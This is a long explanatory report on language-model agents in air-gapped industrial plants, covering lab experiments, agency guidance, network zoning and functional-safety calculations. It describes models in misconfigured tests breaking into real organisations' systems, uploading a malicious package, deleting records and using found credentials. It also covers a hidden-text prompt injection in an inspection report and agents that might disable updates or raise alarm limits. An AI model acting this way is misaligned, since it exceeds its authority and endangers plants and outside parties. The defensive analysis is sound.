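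Without the software that tracked the plates, the single agent's success rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%, because it couldn't tell a real fault from its own mistakes about the state of the factory. In a real plant, that tracking would depend on sensors, which can be noisy or broken.

Like the bleed valve, the conveyor did not move when a command was sent. A one-line rule in the turbine controller caught the valve fault, which shows that engineers can anticipate some silent faults, although Köhle and colleagues argue that nobody can list them in advance. But the rule could only shut the turbine down. The agents with a coordinator sent the plate round the conveyor the other way and completed the order, in about four and a half minutes on average.

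*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) reports experiments with a physical production line in a University of Stuttgart laboratory. Agents turned 50 requests in ordinary language into production plans, and 88% of the plans ran successfully and did what the user had asked.

In a further test, models had to choose the next command in 100 situations. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right in every routine situation but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts or failed sensors. In one case, a conveyor had failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the model chose to run the conveyor in reverse to clear a "potential jam". Human raters gave its reasoning three out of five for plausibility, and a tired supervisor might well have approved the command.

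Fine-tuning on examples from the line raised GPT-4o's score to 100% and raised the score of a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 37% to 96%. The Llama result is encouraging for isolated plants, which could train a small model for one line and run it on modest hardware. But Xia cautions that such training makes sense only when engineers can characterise the situations the model will encounter. They can include only exceptions they have already thought of in the training data. People also monitored the laboratory experiments continuously and could step in.

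None of these reports describes a live air-gapped plant that lets a language-model agent act on its process. GE Vernova's two plants are live and air-gapped, but their assistant can't act on the process. Köhle and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which agents controlled machines on a physical shop floor, but it relied on cloud models. Ren and colleagues' review, led from Beihang University, finds existing methods still limited in process control. A plant may have gone further without reporting it, since the rules that keep usage data on site would also keep such a trial from the public.

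### What governments advise

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in OT with seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set rules for it, test it, and build in oversight and a way to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. They say operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. GE Vernova answered that question by building two prototypes, which it then abandoned.

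They warn against letting language models make safety decisions because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety, so the warning doesn't exclude language models from plants, or even from running equipment. An agent that chooses the order of jobs on a packaging line may never make a safety decision. An assistant that explains a turbine trip only advises, but it comes closer to making one because an engineer may rely on the explanation when deciding whether to restart.

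The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person taking part in the decision, because they are concerned that problems can escalate before staff notice them. For systems that only make recommendations, they suggest reviewing those recommendations through the plant's existing process for managing changes. They also want buyers to ask vendors what AI a product contains, whether it can run without a constant connection and whether the operator can switch it off.

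*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guidance on agents that followed from ASD's ACSC in May 2026, is more restrictive. Six agencies from five countries recommend that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend starting small and increasing an agent's autonomy in steps. They say people should approve actions that would do serious damage if they went wrong, and that the agent should not decide which actions those are.

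The agencies give the example of an agent responsible for keeping a system running that disables security updates because they require restarts. An agent in a plant might similarly raise an alarm limit to avoid a shutdown. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote this second document for office IT, and it refers readers to the earlier guidance for OT. If a plant applied it strictly, it would exclude even a read-only agent that searches control logic, because the December guidance lists logic diagrams among the data most valuable to attackers. That seems too strict for an agent on an isolated server, where the data would be harder to steal. The advice to start with low-risk tasks suits a plant much better.

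### The case for more autonomy

Fixed programs work well when engineers know what will happen. Köhle and colleagues point out that factories increasingly make small batches of customised products, so engineers have to keep reprogramming the machines. Xia adds that there are too many possible combinations of tasks and equipment states to write a rule for each, and that the necessary expertise is scarce and expensive. For simple, repetitive work, Xia still considers an ordinary PLC more efficient and reliable.

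Plants already let software act without human approval. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) adjust valves all day, and CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some modern controllers run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads. Requiring a person to approve every action of a language-model agent would hold it to a stricter rule than this software.

Plants can reasonably be somewhat stricter with agents than with PLC programs. Engineers can test a PLC program against known inputs and expect the same outputs next time, but the free agent at GE Vernova retrieved different evidence when asked the same question again. A person doesn't have to approve every step, though, because fixed software can also restrict an agent, as it did in the simulated factory by hiding impossible functions. Software checks also don't depend on someone staying alert through a night shift.

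Waiting for approval can do harm too. If a conveyor sticks while the only engineer is at the other end of the site, the agent may know another route but be unable to use it until the engineer approves. Allowing an agent to stop equipment but not start it also carries risk, because a sudden stop in a continuous process can be dangerous or very expensive.

So far, the experiments support autonomy where mistakes are minor and easy to undo, as with wooden blocks, but not where a mistake could cause a fire or a toxic release. Even the better arrangements in the simulated factory failed in one out of five runs with a hidden fault, and which arrangement did best depended on a fault that nobody would know about beforehand.

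Köhle and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives the agent less authority. The agent would work out a sequence of commands in simulation, and an engineer would review the finished program before it ran on real machines. This would keep much of the benefit for customised orders, which usually leave time to prepare, but if a fault occurred during a run, the plant would still have to wait for an engineer.

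## What an air gap blocks and what it lets through

Keeping outsiders out of a plant's network and keeping an agent's effects inside it are separate protections, and a plant can have one without the other. A data diode that points outward blocks commands from outside but lets the agent's output leave. If the diode points inward, perhaps to deliver software updates, the plant's data stays on site but a harmful file could get in. Operators who think little can go wrong on a closed network may feel safer giving an agent more authority, but they are treating the two protections as one.

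An air gap doesn't limit what the agent does to the equipment inside. An agent with permission to move a bleed valve can move it at the wrong moment whether or not the site has an internet connection. The physical effects can also spread beyond the site without a network, as when toxic gas drifts over the fence or a bad batch of medicine leaves on a lorry.

The air gap still prevents live communication between the agent and anyone outside the plant, so an intruder abroad can't type instructions to the agent, and the agent can't send process settings to a competitor. An attacker who gets a harmful file into the plant has to decide beforehand what it will do, because they can't watch the results and adjust the file.

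### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, met that condition. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control network had no internet connection. The worm probably came in on a USB drive or a contractor's laptop. It searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and changed the speed of the centrifuges they ran, while the control-room screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists and researchers commonly attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

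The worm also escaped and infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, so both claims were false at Natanz. The damage came from controllers running their equipment at the wrong speeds. The case still shapes policy, and in July 2025 a US congressional subcommittee held a hearing on Stuxnet and later threats, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026).

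Stuxnet's makers had to know the plant's equipment in detail before they started. A plant with an AI agent already has software on site that can search the control logic and adapt to what it finds. An attacker who could steer that agent would probably need to know much less in advance.

### What people carry across the gap

In CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (29 April 2026), five US departments and agencies advise plants not to rely on isolation alone. Zero trust means that no person, device or program gets access merely because it is already inside the network. The agencies warn that "air gaps can be bridged" and tell operators to avoid products that rely on an air gap for security.

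Removable media are the obvious route across an air gap, because an isolated plant can hardly work without them. The agencies recommend encrypting everything on the drives, checking digital signatures before opening files, restricting who may use the drives and auditing their use. They also recommend opening files first in a sandbox, a closed test environment, where feasible.

A contractor's laptop is harder to control than a USB drive. It may have recently been on a hotel's wireless network, and if it connects to a phone while plugged into the plant's network, it can link the plant to the internet without the connection appearing on the network diagram. At minimum, the agencies want some way to limit and monitor outside companies' access. One simple method would be to lend contractors a laptop that never leaves the site.

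Updates come from companies the plant trusts, and attackers have exploited that trust by tampering with vendors' software. A digital signature reveals changes made to a file after the vendor signed it, but not changes an intruder made inside the vendor's systems before then.

Model updates are hard to check because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its 35 billion weights. A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the provider released, so the plant's review of updates should include testing the new model's behaviour. Some formats for model weights can also contain program code that runs when a server loads the file, so a plant should insist on a format that holds only data.

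### Hidden instructions in plant documents

Documents are a less familiar risk, because an ordinary manual can't do anything until somebody reads it. But a language model receives the user's question, the system's rules and the retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it doesn't reliably keep them apart. Someone can therefore write an instruction into a document and have the model follow it, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

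Someone with no access to the plant's network can still get instructions to an AI agent inside it by hiding them in a document. For example, a contractor's inspection report could contain white text on a white background telling any AI system that reads it to describe a certain pump as fit for restart. An engineer would see a normal report. The text would have no effect until someone asked about that pump, perhaps months later, and the search software put the report into the agent's prompt. The same instruction could also appear in an alarm description, a shift log or a comment in the control logic.

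The damage depends on the agent's authority. An agent that advises might give false reassurance, one that writes programs might leave out a check, and one that controls equipment might start the pump. With GE Vernova's assistant, a planted sentence could distort the model's explanation but not the map of control logic shown beside it.

Plants can strip documents down to their visible text, record who supplied each one, and have an engineer read outside documents before the agent does. These steps would catch the white text but would probably miss a false instruction that reads like ordinary maintenance advice, such as the wrong warm-up time for a compressor, which could fool a person too. Limiting what the agent can do is therefore more dependable than cleaning everything it reads.

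### Declared and verified air gaps

An air gap is declared when someone states that it exists, for example in a network drawing, a contract or the agent's own prompt. It is verified once somebody has tested it and recorded when and how they did so.

In 2026, cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models relied on an air gap that did not exist. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, models entered the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

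The models behaved differently from one another:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.
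- An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a full replica, and broke into outside accounts. It stopped when it recognised the mistake.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that description and called the behaviour misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

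The company found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The models also ran without the filters Anthropic puts on its released products. In a simulated version of the test, newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

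Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which is a good argument for real air gaps. A separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August doesn't bear on the point because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

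The false declaration also stood for months. The earliest incident dates from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Few plants would keep records that detailed.

An agent in a plant has no instruction to break into anything, so an accidental internet connection would usually be less dramatic there. A more worrying equivalent is a cable or wrong address that connects an agent to the live controller when it is supposed to be practising on a simulator. Engineers trying to test an agent's commands safely could cause this with a configuration error, and the agent would then move real valves after being told it was working in a simulation.

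The security company Sophos concludes from the incidents that users should assume an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until they have verified that their containment prevents it. To verify this for an agent server in a plant, staff would first physically inspect every cable, modem and wireless card. They would then try to reach an outside machine from the server, using the agent's account and tools. They would also record network traffic for several weeks to catch links that open only occasionally, and repeat the checks after each contractor's visit or network change. A simulator needs the same checks, plus confirmation that no route leads from it to a real controller.

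Staff should be careful about testing the rest of the network this way. CISA and its partners caution that active scanning can knock older devices offline and that automated tools may find only part of an air-gapped network.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial control system security, calls for dividing the inside of a plant into zones connected by conduits, as well as protecting its edge. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication channels between zones that the plant controls and protects together. Engineers assign each zone a target security level from 1, which covers accidental misuse, to 4, which covers attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources.

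Zones differ from the levels of the Purdue model, which sort equipment by purpose. Two controllers at level 1 can belong to different zones if one runs a reactor and the other runs the car-park lights. Likewise, an agent server at level 3 doesn't have to share a zone with the historian. The standard also calls for separating safety systems, which attackers reached in the Triton attack, from other equipment, and for doing the same with devices that connect only temporarily, such as contractors' laptops.

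The American agencies present their zero-trust advice as consistent with the IEC 62443 standards. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* notes that the International Society of Automation, which develops the standards jointly with the IEC, had already mapped them to zero-trust goals in August 2024. Real intrusions also provide some evidence that internal divisions help. SANS, a security training organisation, writes in a commentary on a 2026 report by the security company Dragos that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact in networks without strong divisions. It adds that similar intrusions were slower and easier to notice in better-structured networks.

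Three further rules matter for an agent. Least privilege means it gets only the access its job requires. A separate identity means it has its own account, so staff can tell its actions from an engineer's in the logs and disable it without locking anyone out. Denial by default means the network blocks every connection that nobody has specifically allowed. OpenShell applies this last rule on the agent's own machine, but a firewall outside that machine should apply it too, in case OpenShell fails.

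### The connections of one agent server

One example is an assistant that explains turbine trips at a fully air-gapped power station. Its server sits in its own zone, and the plant allows seven connections.

| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Historian and alarm server | Copies of both in the agent's zone | Measurements and alarms, through a data diode |
| Agent server | Those copies | Read-only queries |
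| Separate terminals in the control room | Agent server | Questions and their answers, under each person's own login |
| Transfer station | Agent server | Checked documents, control-logic exports and model files, only while staff hold the connection open |
| Maintenance computer | Agent server | Administration, only during planned work |
| Agent server | Log server | New entries, which the agent cannot then read, change or delete |
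| Clock in the agent's zone | Agent server | Time signals, so that log entries can be matched with alarms |

The firewall blocks everything else, including connections to the controllers, the safety instrumented system (SIS), the engineers' programming computers and the office network. The transfer station, maintenance computer and log server must have no link to the control network, or traffic could bypass the diode.

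The diode is the strongest part of this design, because it leaves no return path that a stolen password or software flaw could open. It also makes the design more awkward, because queries can't pass through it and software on the control side has to keep pushing new data to the copies. Control-room staff need separate terminals to question the agent, since using their ordinary screens would create a two-way link with the control network.

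If engineers have to retype long sections of code from the agent's terminal, somebody will eventually undermine the air gap by using a USB stick. A plant can plan for this by providing an approved way to carry files across, with a check at each end.

If the agent's account can search every document on the site, a trainee could use the agent to read files that the trainee's own login would not open. The search software should apply the permissions of the person asking. Staff should also remove passwords from old maintenance and commissioning reports before the agent can search them, because an agent may use credentials it comes across, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

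CISA and its partners insist that people keep emergency access to OT systems through short-lived, closely audited accounts. The agent shouldn't have one of these accounts. The agencies also accept that many older devices can't support modern access controls, and that copying office security wholesale into a plant wouldn't work. But an agent server is new equipment, so a plant can require all these controls on it from the first day.

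An agent that acts on the process needs another conduit. The guide describes setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so a plant that wants the agent to adjust one cooling fan could let it write that fan's set point and nothing else. A gateway outside the agent could accept only values between 40% and 60% of full speed and limit how fast they change. These limits restrict the agent's commands, but a permitted command could still be wrong, such as setting the fan to 40% on the hottest day of the year.

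### Testing the barriers against AI models

Except for the diode, most of these barriers depend on software and correct settings, and a capable model may get past them. The American technology and consulting company Booz Allen tested this in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a simulated manufacturing plant with hundreds of office and OT devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, on a network with layered zones like a working factory's. The testers told the models the boundaries of the network's sections but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on OT.

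Townsend (2026) also reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective across eight scenarios. In the last scenario, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Several specialists used to need days to do this kind of work.

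Firewalls, internal divisions and security software slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The models often found another route. The laboratory had a supervisory gateway with open connections to fourteen devices across both production areas, so control of the gateway gave access to all of them. Control of an agent server with broad permissions would give an attacker similar access.

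Meeting all eight objectives doesn't mean every attempt succeeded. The models paused for a person's approval before any physical action, so the 16 minutes don't show how quickly an unsupervised model could cause damage. Booz Allen also sells defences against AI-driven attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results.

Results from tests by Frenos, another security company, varied much more. Its researchers asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems from information about the targets, without carrying them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers also counted as frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models. It used fairly simple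 software to guide them, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

Dragos reported in May that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector system as a possible route to OT. Pogorelec writes that there was no evidence the intruder reached the control systems.

A real air gap would obstruct this kind of attack, because an intruder using a hosted model needs a live connection between that model and the target. But the plant's own agent starts inside the barrier that the Booz Allen models had to cross first. It is likely to run on open weights, so the Frenos results for open models are more relevant. Those results are lower for now, but an isolated plant will probably install better open models as they appear.

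An agent's ability to carry out an attack depends on how much computing it uses as well as on the model. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compared seven models on simulated attacks against an office network and an industrial control system. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing used on the task was multiplied by the same factor, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A plant can therefore limit what its agent could do in an attack by capping how long it may work on one question. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, while GE Vernova's assistant usually needs only seconds.

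## Functional safety: protection that does not depend on the agent

Network barriers limit which commands an agent can send, but a permitted command can still be wrong for current conditions. Plants had this problem long before language models, because controllers fail and people make mistakes. They usually address it with a safety instrumented system (SIS), which acts on its own measurements regardless of what caused the problem. The SIS doesn't depend on the model's provider, so an air gap doesn't weaken it.

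Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such protection working correctly when needed. Engineers in many industries follow IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or a version adapted to their own industry. For refineries, chemical works and similar plants, that version is IEC 61511.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Engineers who apply IEC 61508 start by asking how the equipment could cause harm. For example, in a reactor where two chemicals give off heat as they mix, the pressure can rise until the vessel bursts if the feed comes in too fast. The engineers estimate how often this would happen without protection and compare this estimate with the risk the company will tolerate.

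Suppose faulty feed control causes dangerous pressure once every ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst no more than once every 1,000 years. Protection must then stop at least 99 of every 100 of these events. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, perhaps with a smaller vessel, and add protective devices only for the risk that remains. If a redesign isn't practical, they can assign the whole risk reduction to one safety function that closes the feed valve when the pressure reaches 10 bar. The function includes the sensor, the logic and the valve, because the reactor is unprotected if any one of them fails.

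IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, the level depends on the average probability that it will fail on demand, that is, when the process reaches the limit and the function has to act.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
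| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The reactor's function may fail no more than once in 100 demands, so it needs SIL 2. That level comes from the engineers' own analysis, since IEC 61508 doesn't prescribe one for any particular hazard. The table stops at 0.00001 because that is the best a single, fairly complex programmable system can currently achieve, according to the voting draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025).

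The engineers must then prove that the function meets its SIL. They calculate how often the hardware will fail, test the finished function on the real reactor and have someone sufficiently independent assess the evidence. After any modification, staff repeat the steps it affects.

### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure, such as a broken valve spring, happens at an unpredictable time. Nobody can say which valve will fail next, but records from thousands of valves give a fairly good estimate of the failure rate.

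A systematic failure has a definite cause and recurs whenever the same conditions do. If an engineer typed 100 bar instead of 10 as the pressure limit, the reactor's safety function would fail every time, however new its parts were. Fitting a second controller with the same program wouldn't help. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the procedures removes such a fault.

Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are all systematic. IEC acknowledges in the draft that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures. The standard instead prescribes methods for avoiding and controlling them, and a company that meets all the requirements may claim the target figure for its safety function. The calculated probability therefore covers hardware failures, on the assumption that careful work has dealt with the systematic ones.

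### The reactor's safety function in numbers

Suppose the reactor's function fails dangerously, without anyone noticing, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance that the function has silently failed is close to zero. It grows steadily to about 0.0175 just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

(2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760) / 2 ≈ 0.0088

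This assumes that the test finds every hidden fault, that staff repair faults at once and that demands are equally likely at any time of year. The result only just meets SIL 2. If the test interval increases from 12 months to 14, the average rises above 0.01 and the function no longer meets SIL 2.

With one demand every ten years, the expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.0088, or about 0.0009 a year. That is about one accident every 1,100 years, which meets the company's target.

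Suppose the operator lets an agent adjust the feed, and its errors raise demands on the safety function to one a year. The function hasn't changed and still meets SIL 2, but the expected number of accidents rises tenfold, to about 0.0088 a year, or one in 114 years. Staff would have to test the function about every five weeks to get back to the old figure by testing alone. Alternatively, they could upgrade it to SIL 3 or reduce the agent's errors.

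The extra risk is easy to overlook because the safety function would still work in about 99 out of 100 demands. A year of successful shutdowns would show that the original calculation no longer holds, but staff might see it as proof that the plant can cope with the agent.

A plant can check for this without the provider's help by counting shutdowns and comparing them with the rate in its safety analysis. If demands really came once in ten years, the chance of two or more in the agent's first year would be about 1 in 200. Two shutdowns in that year would therefore be a good reason to take the feed away from the agent until someone finds the cause.

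*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, likewise warns that an AI system may increase the number of demands on a safety system, and with it the risk of a wrong response. But an agent could also reduce demands, for example by noticing early that a cooling pump is failing. The published experiments with agents on production lines measured completed tasks rather than safety shutdowns, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

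### When demands become frequent

The probability of failure on demand applies only up to one demand a year. Above that rate, multiplying this probability by the number of demands soon gives impossible answers, as the reactor example shows. The second column below is the number of demands multiplied by 0.0088. The third accounts for the fact that a demand can reveal a hidden failure before the yearly test does, and staff then repair it.

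| Demands a year | Accidents a year, simple multiplication | Accidents a year, with failures found by demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.016 |

The function fails about 0.0175 times a year. If staff repair it after each accident, each failure can let through at most one accident, so there cannot be more accidents than failures. Multiplying ten demands a year by the average probability that the function has failed gives five times as many accidents as failures, because that probability assumes each failure stays hidden for half a year on average. The next demand would actually expose the failure within weeks by causing an accident.

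As demands become more frequent, nearly every dangerous failure leads to an accident before a test can find it, and the accident rate approaches the function's dangerous failure rate. IEC 61508 therefore rates such functions by dangerous failures per hour, with bands from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1 down to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. The reactor's function, at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, meets only SIL 1. An agent that caused a demand every month would thus lower the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1 without altering it. A yearly test would also help much less, because about twelve demands would occur between tests.

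### Why a language model does not fit the evidence

An operator might wonder whether a good enough model could perform the safety function itself. Evidence that ordinary software can perform a safety function starts with a written specification. Engineers trace each part of the program back to the specification, test the parts separately and then together, and repeat the relevant tests after a change. The reactor's rule is easy to check this way because an engineer can read it, feed in 9.9 and 10.1 bar, and see whether the valve closes at the right point.

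ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), lists several reasons why AI is hard to verify. There may be no specification to test against, and engineers may be unable to examine one behaviour separately from the rest. Tests cover only a small part of the situations the system might meet, its behaviour is hard to predict, and its performance can drift over time. A language model has most of these problems. Its 35 billion weights contain no identifiable part for closing feed valves, and a differently worded maintenance note in the prompt could change its answer. The weights on an isolated server stay fixed, which prevents one kind of drift, but performance can still drift as the plant changes.

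A plant could try to replace this evidence with a very large number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, the plant would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure. For 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. The calculation works only if the tests resemble real emergencies, and plants rarely have enough records of those. Staff would also have to repeat the tests whenever they replaced the model.

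A small experiment shows roughly how far some models are from this. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four open models on whether to allow commands to industrial controllers. The test included 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was safe in one machine state and unsafe in the other. For example, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" was acceptable when a light curtain, a beam that detects people, was clear, but not when something interrupted it.

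Without the machine's state, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart, because it received the same text for both. Any safeguard that reads only the request has this problem, including the content filters that providers often supply. When the prompt included the state and the rules, the best model, Mistral Small, got 13 of the 15 pairs right, and the worst, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, got none. Across all 50 cases, Mistral Small allowed one of the 33 unsafe commands. That is a higher failure rate than SIL 2 permits, although it would be impressive for a colleague giving advice.

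A simple program that applied the rules to the machine's state got all 50 cases right, but this isn't independent evidence of safety because the same rules supplied the correct answers. Still, when engineers can write the rule down, a few lines of code and a sensor seem a much better safety function than a language model. The test was small, the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, and newer models would probably do better.

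Higher scores alone wouldn't fill the gap in evidence. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's proposed action is acceptable as well as whether its diagnosis is right. A model might correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still propose an action that relies on a faulty flow meter or exceeds the model's authority. An action that fails any essential check gets no overall score, so strong answers elsewhere cannot make up for it. This is much closer to how safety engineers work than averaging scores, but Misra and colleagues warn that no score counts as functional-safety certification.

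According to *AI at work* (2021), IEC 61508 rates AI for correcting faults as "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1 and advises against it at the three higher levels. The review *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) found no strong connection between the available test methods and standards such as IEC 61508. In *Agent Manufacturing*, Zhang (2026) expects agents to take over much of the coordination in factories, but still describes verifying such factories as an "open research problem".

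### TR 5469, TS 22440 and the third edition

TR 5469 gives engineers a way to sort uses of AI by their effect on safety. The report contains guidance rather than requirements. Its usage levels run from A to D, and the table gives examples of how they apply to plants.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety system | A model decides when to close the reactor's feed valve |
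| A2 | Supports a safety system without making its decisions | A model checks a safety sensor for signs of wear |
| B | Helps to develop a safety system | An agent writes code for the safety controller |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent adjusts the feed, changing how often the pressure reaches its limit |
| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A read-only assistant searches old maintenance reports |

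Level B is also split, according to whether the finished function can make automated decisions. For agents, level C is probably the most important because it is easy to mistake for D. An agent with no connection to the SIS may still belong in C, since it can increase the demands on the SIS through the process. ISO/IEC give a changed demand rate as their example of level C.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but other known methods can supply the missing assurance. For Class III, nobody yet has a sufficient set of methods. A large language model that made safety decisions would probably belong in Class III today.

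These classes matter more now because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 builds on them. The 2025 draft of its general part applies to Class I, and to Class II when used with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions Class III only in a note, which allows a SIL to apply to the hardware that runs Class III software. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL-rated computer with a language model on it, although the rating would cover only the computer.

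TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and worked examples. According to IET, ISO and IEC approved the project in September 2023 and planned to publish it in 2026. The examples were still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. The scope of the guidance part includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. A plant with an agent needs these conventional functions far more often than it needs AI inside the safety function.

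Voting on the third edition's general part closed on 13 November 2026, when the part was still in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so plants continue to use the 2010 edition. The new software part adds requirements for the tools engineers use to develop safety software and for repeating tests after changes (IEC, 2026). Both will matter to a plant whose agent writes code for a safety controller.

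### A separate safety system as a substitute for oversight

An operator with a well-built SIS could reasonably ask why anyone needs to watch the agent. If the agent makes a mistake that raises the pressure, the SIS closes the valve and nobody gets hurt. The SIS works without interpreting the agent's reasoning or relying on someone to read a log, and it protects the plant even against mistakes that a monitor would miss. According to IET's guidance, many AI systems are likely to need a deterministic, rule-based layer that keeps them within safe limits, which supports at least the design behind this argument.

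For the reactor burst, this argument is strong as long as demands stay rare and the protection stays independent. IEC 61511 has rules about independence, and IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as current. The ordinary control system has to be separate enough from the SIS not to compromise it, unless the operator builds that system to the safety standard too. Any equipment or software that could interfere with a safety function has to meet the requirements for that function.

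The operator also may not claim more than a tenfold risk reduction from a protective feature in the ordinary control system. A well-behaved agent in that system therefore couldn't replace a SIL 2 function. The operator would find it hard to justify any credit for the agent's caution when the agent's own mistake starts the event.

An SIS commonly loses its independence by sharing sensors with the agent. Suppose both read the reactor's pressure from one sensor, which sticks at 6 bar. The agent adds more feed because the reading is low enough to allow it, and the SIS does not act because the reading stays below its trip point. IEC 61511 rules out sharing a device whose failure could both create a demand on the SIS and disable its protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

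Separate sensors can still fail together. If the reactor had two complete sets of sensor, logic and valve, either of which could stop the feed, and they failed independently, the average probability that both had failed would be about 0.0001. If one in ten failures affected both sets at once, for instance because both sensors used the same blocked pipe, that probability would be about 0.001. The plant would have paid for a second set that provided only about a tenth of the expected benefit.

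An agent can make a plant's controls and its safety system fail together even if they share no equipment. The same agent might adjust the feed, write the calibration instructions for the safety sensor and draft the procedure for its yearly test. If it confuses two units of pressure, that mistake could create a dangerous condition, stop the safety system from responding and hide the fault from the test. Operators should keep these jobs separate, or at least have someone work out the safety sensor's figures without the agent.

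### Triton and access to safety settings

The separation also fails if the agent can change the SIS. An agent asked to reduce unnecessary shutdowns might do so by raising the pressure limit from 10 bar to 14. The calculated failure probability would still be 0.0088, because the hardware would be as reliable as before, but the function would no longer protect the vessel. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the bypassing of safety measures among the dangers of manipulated AI.

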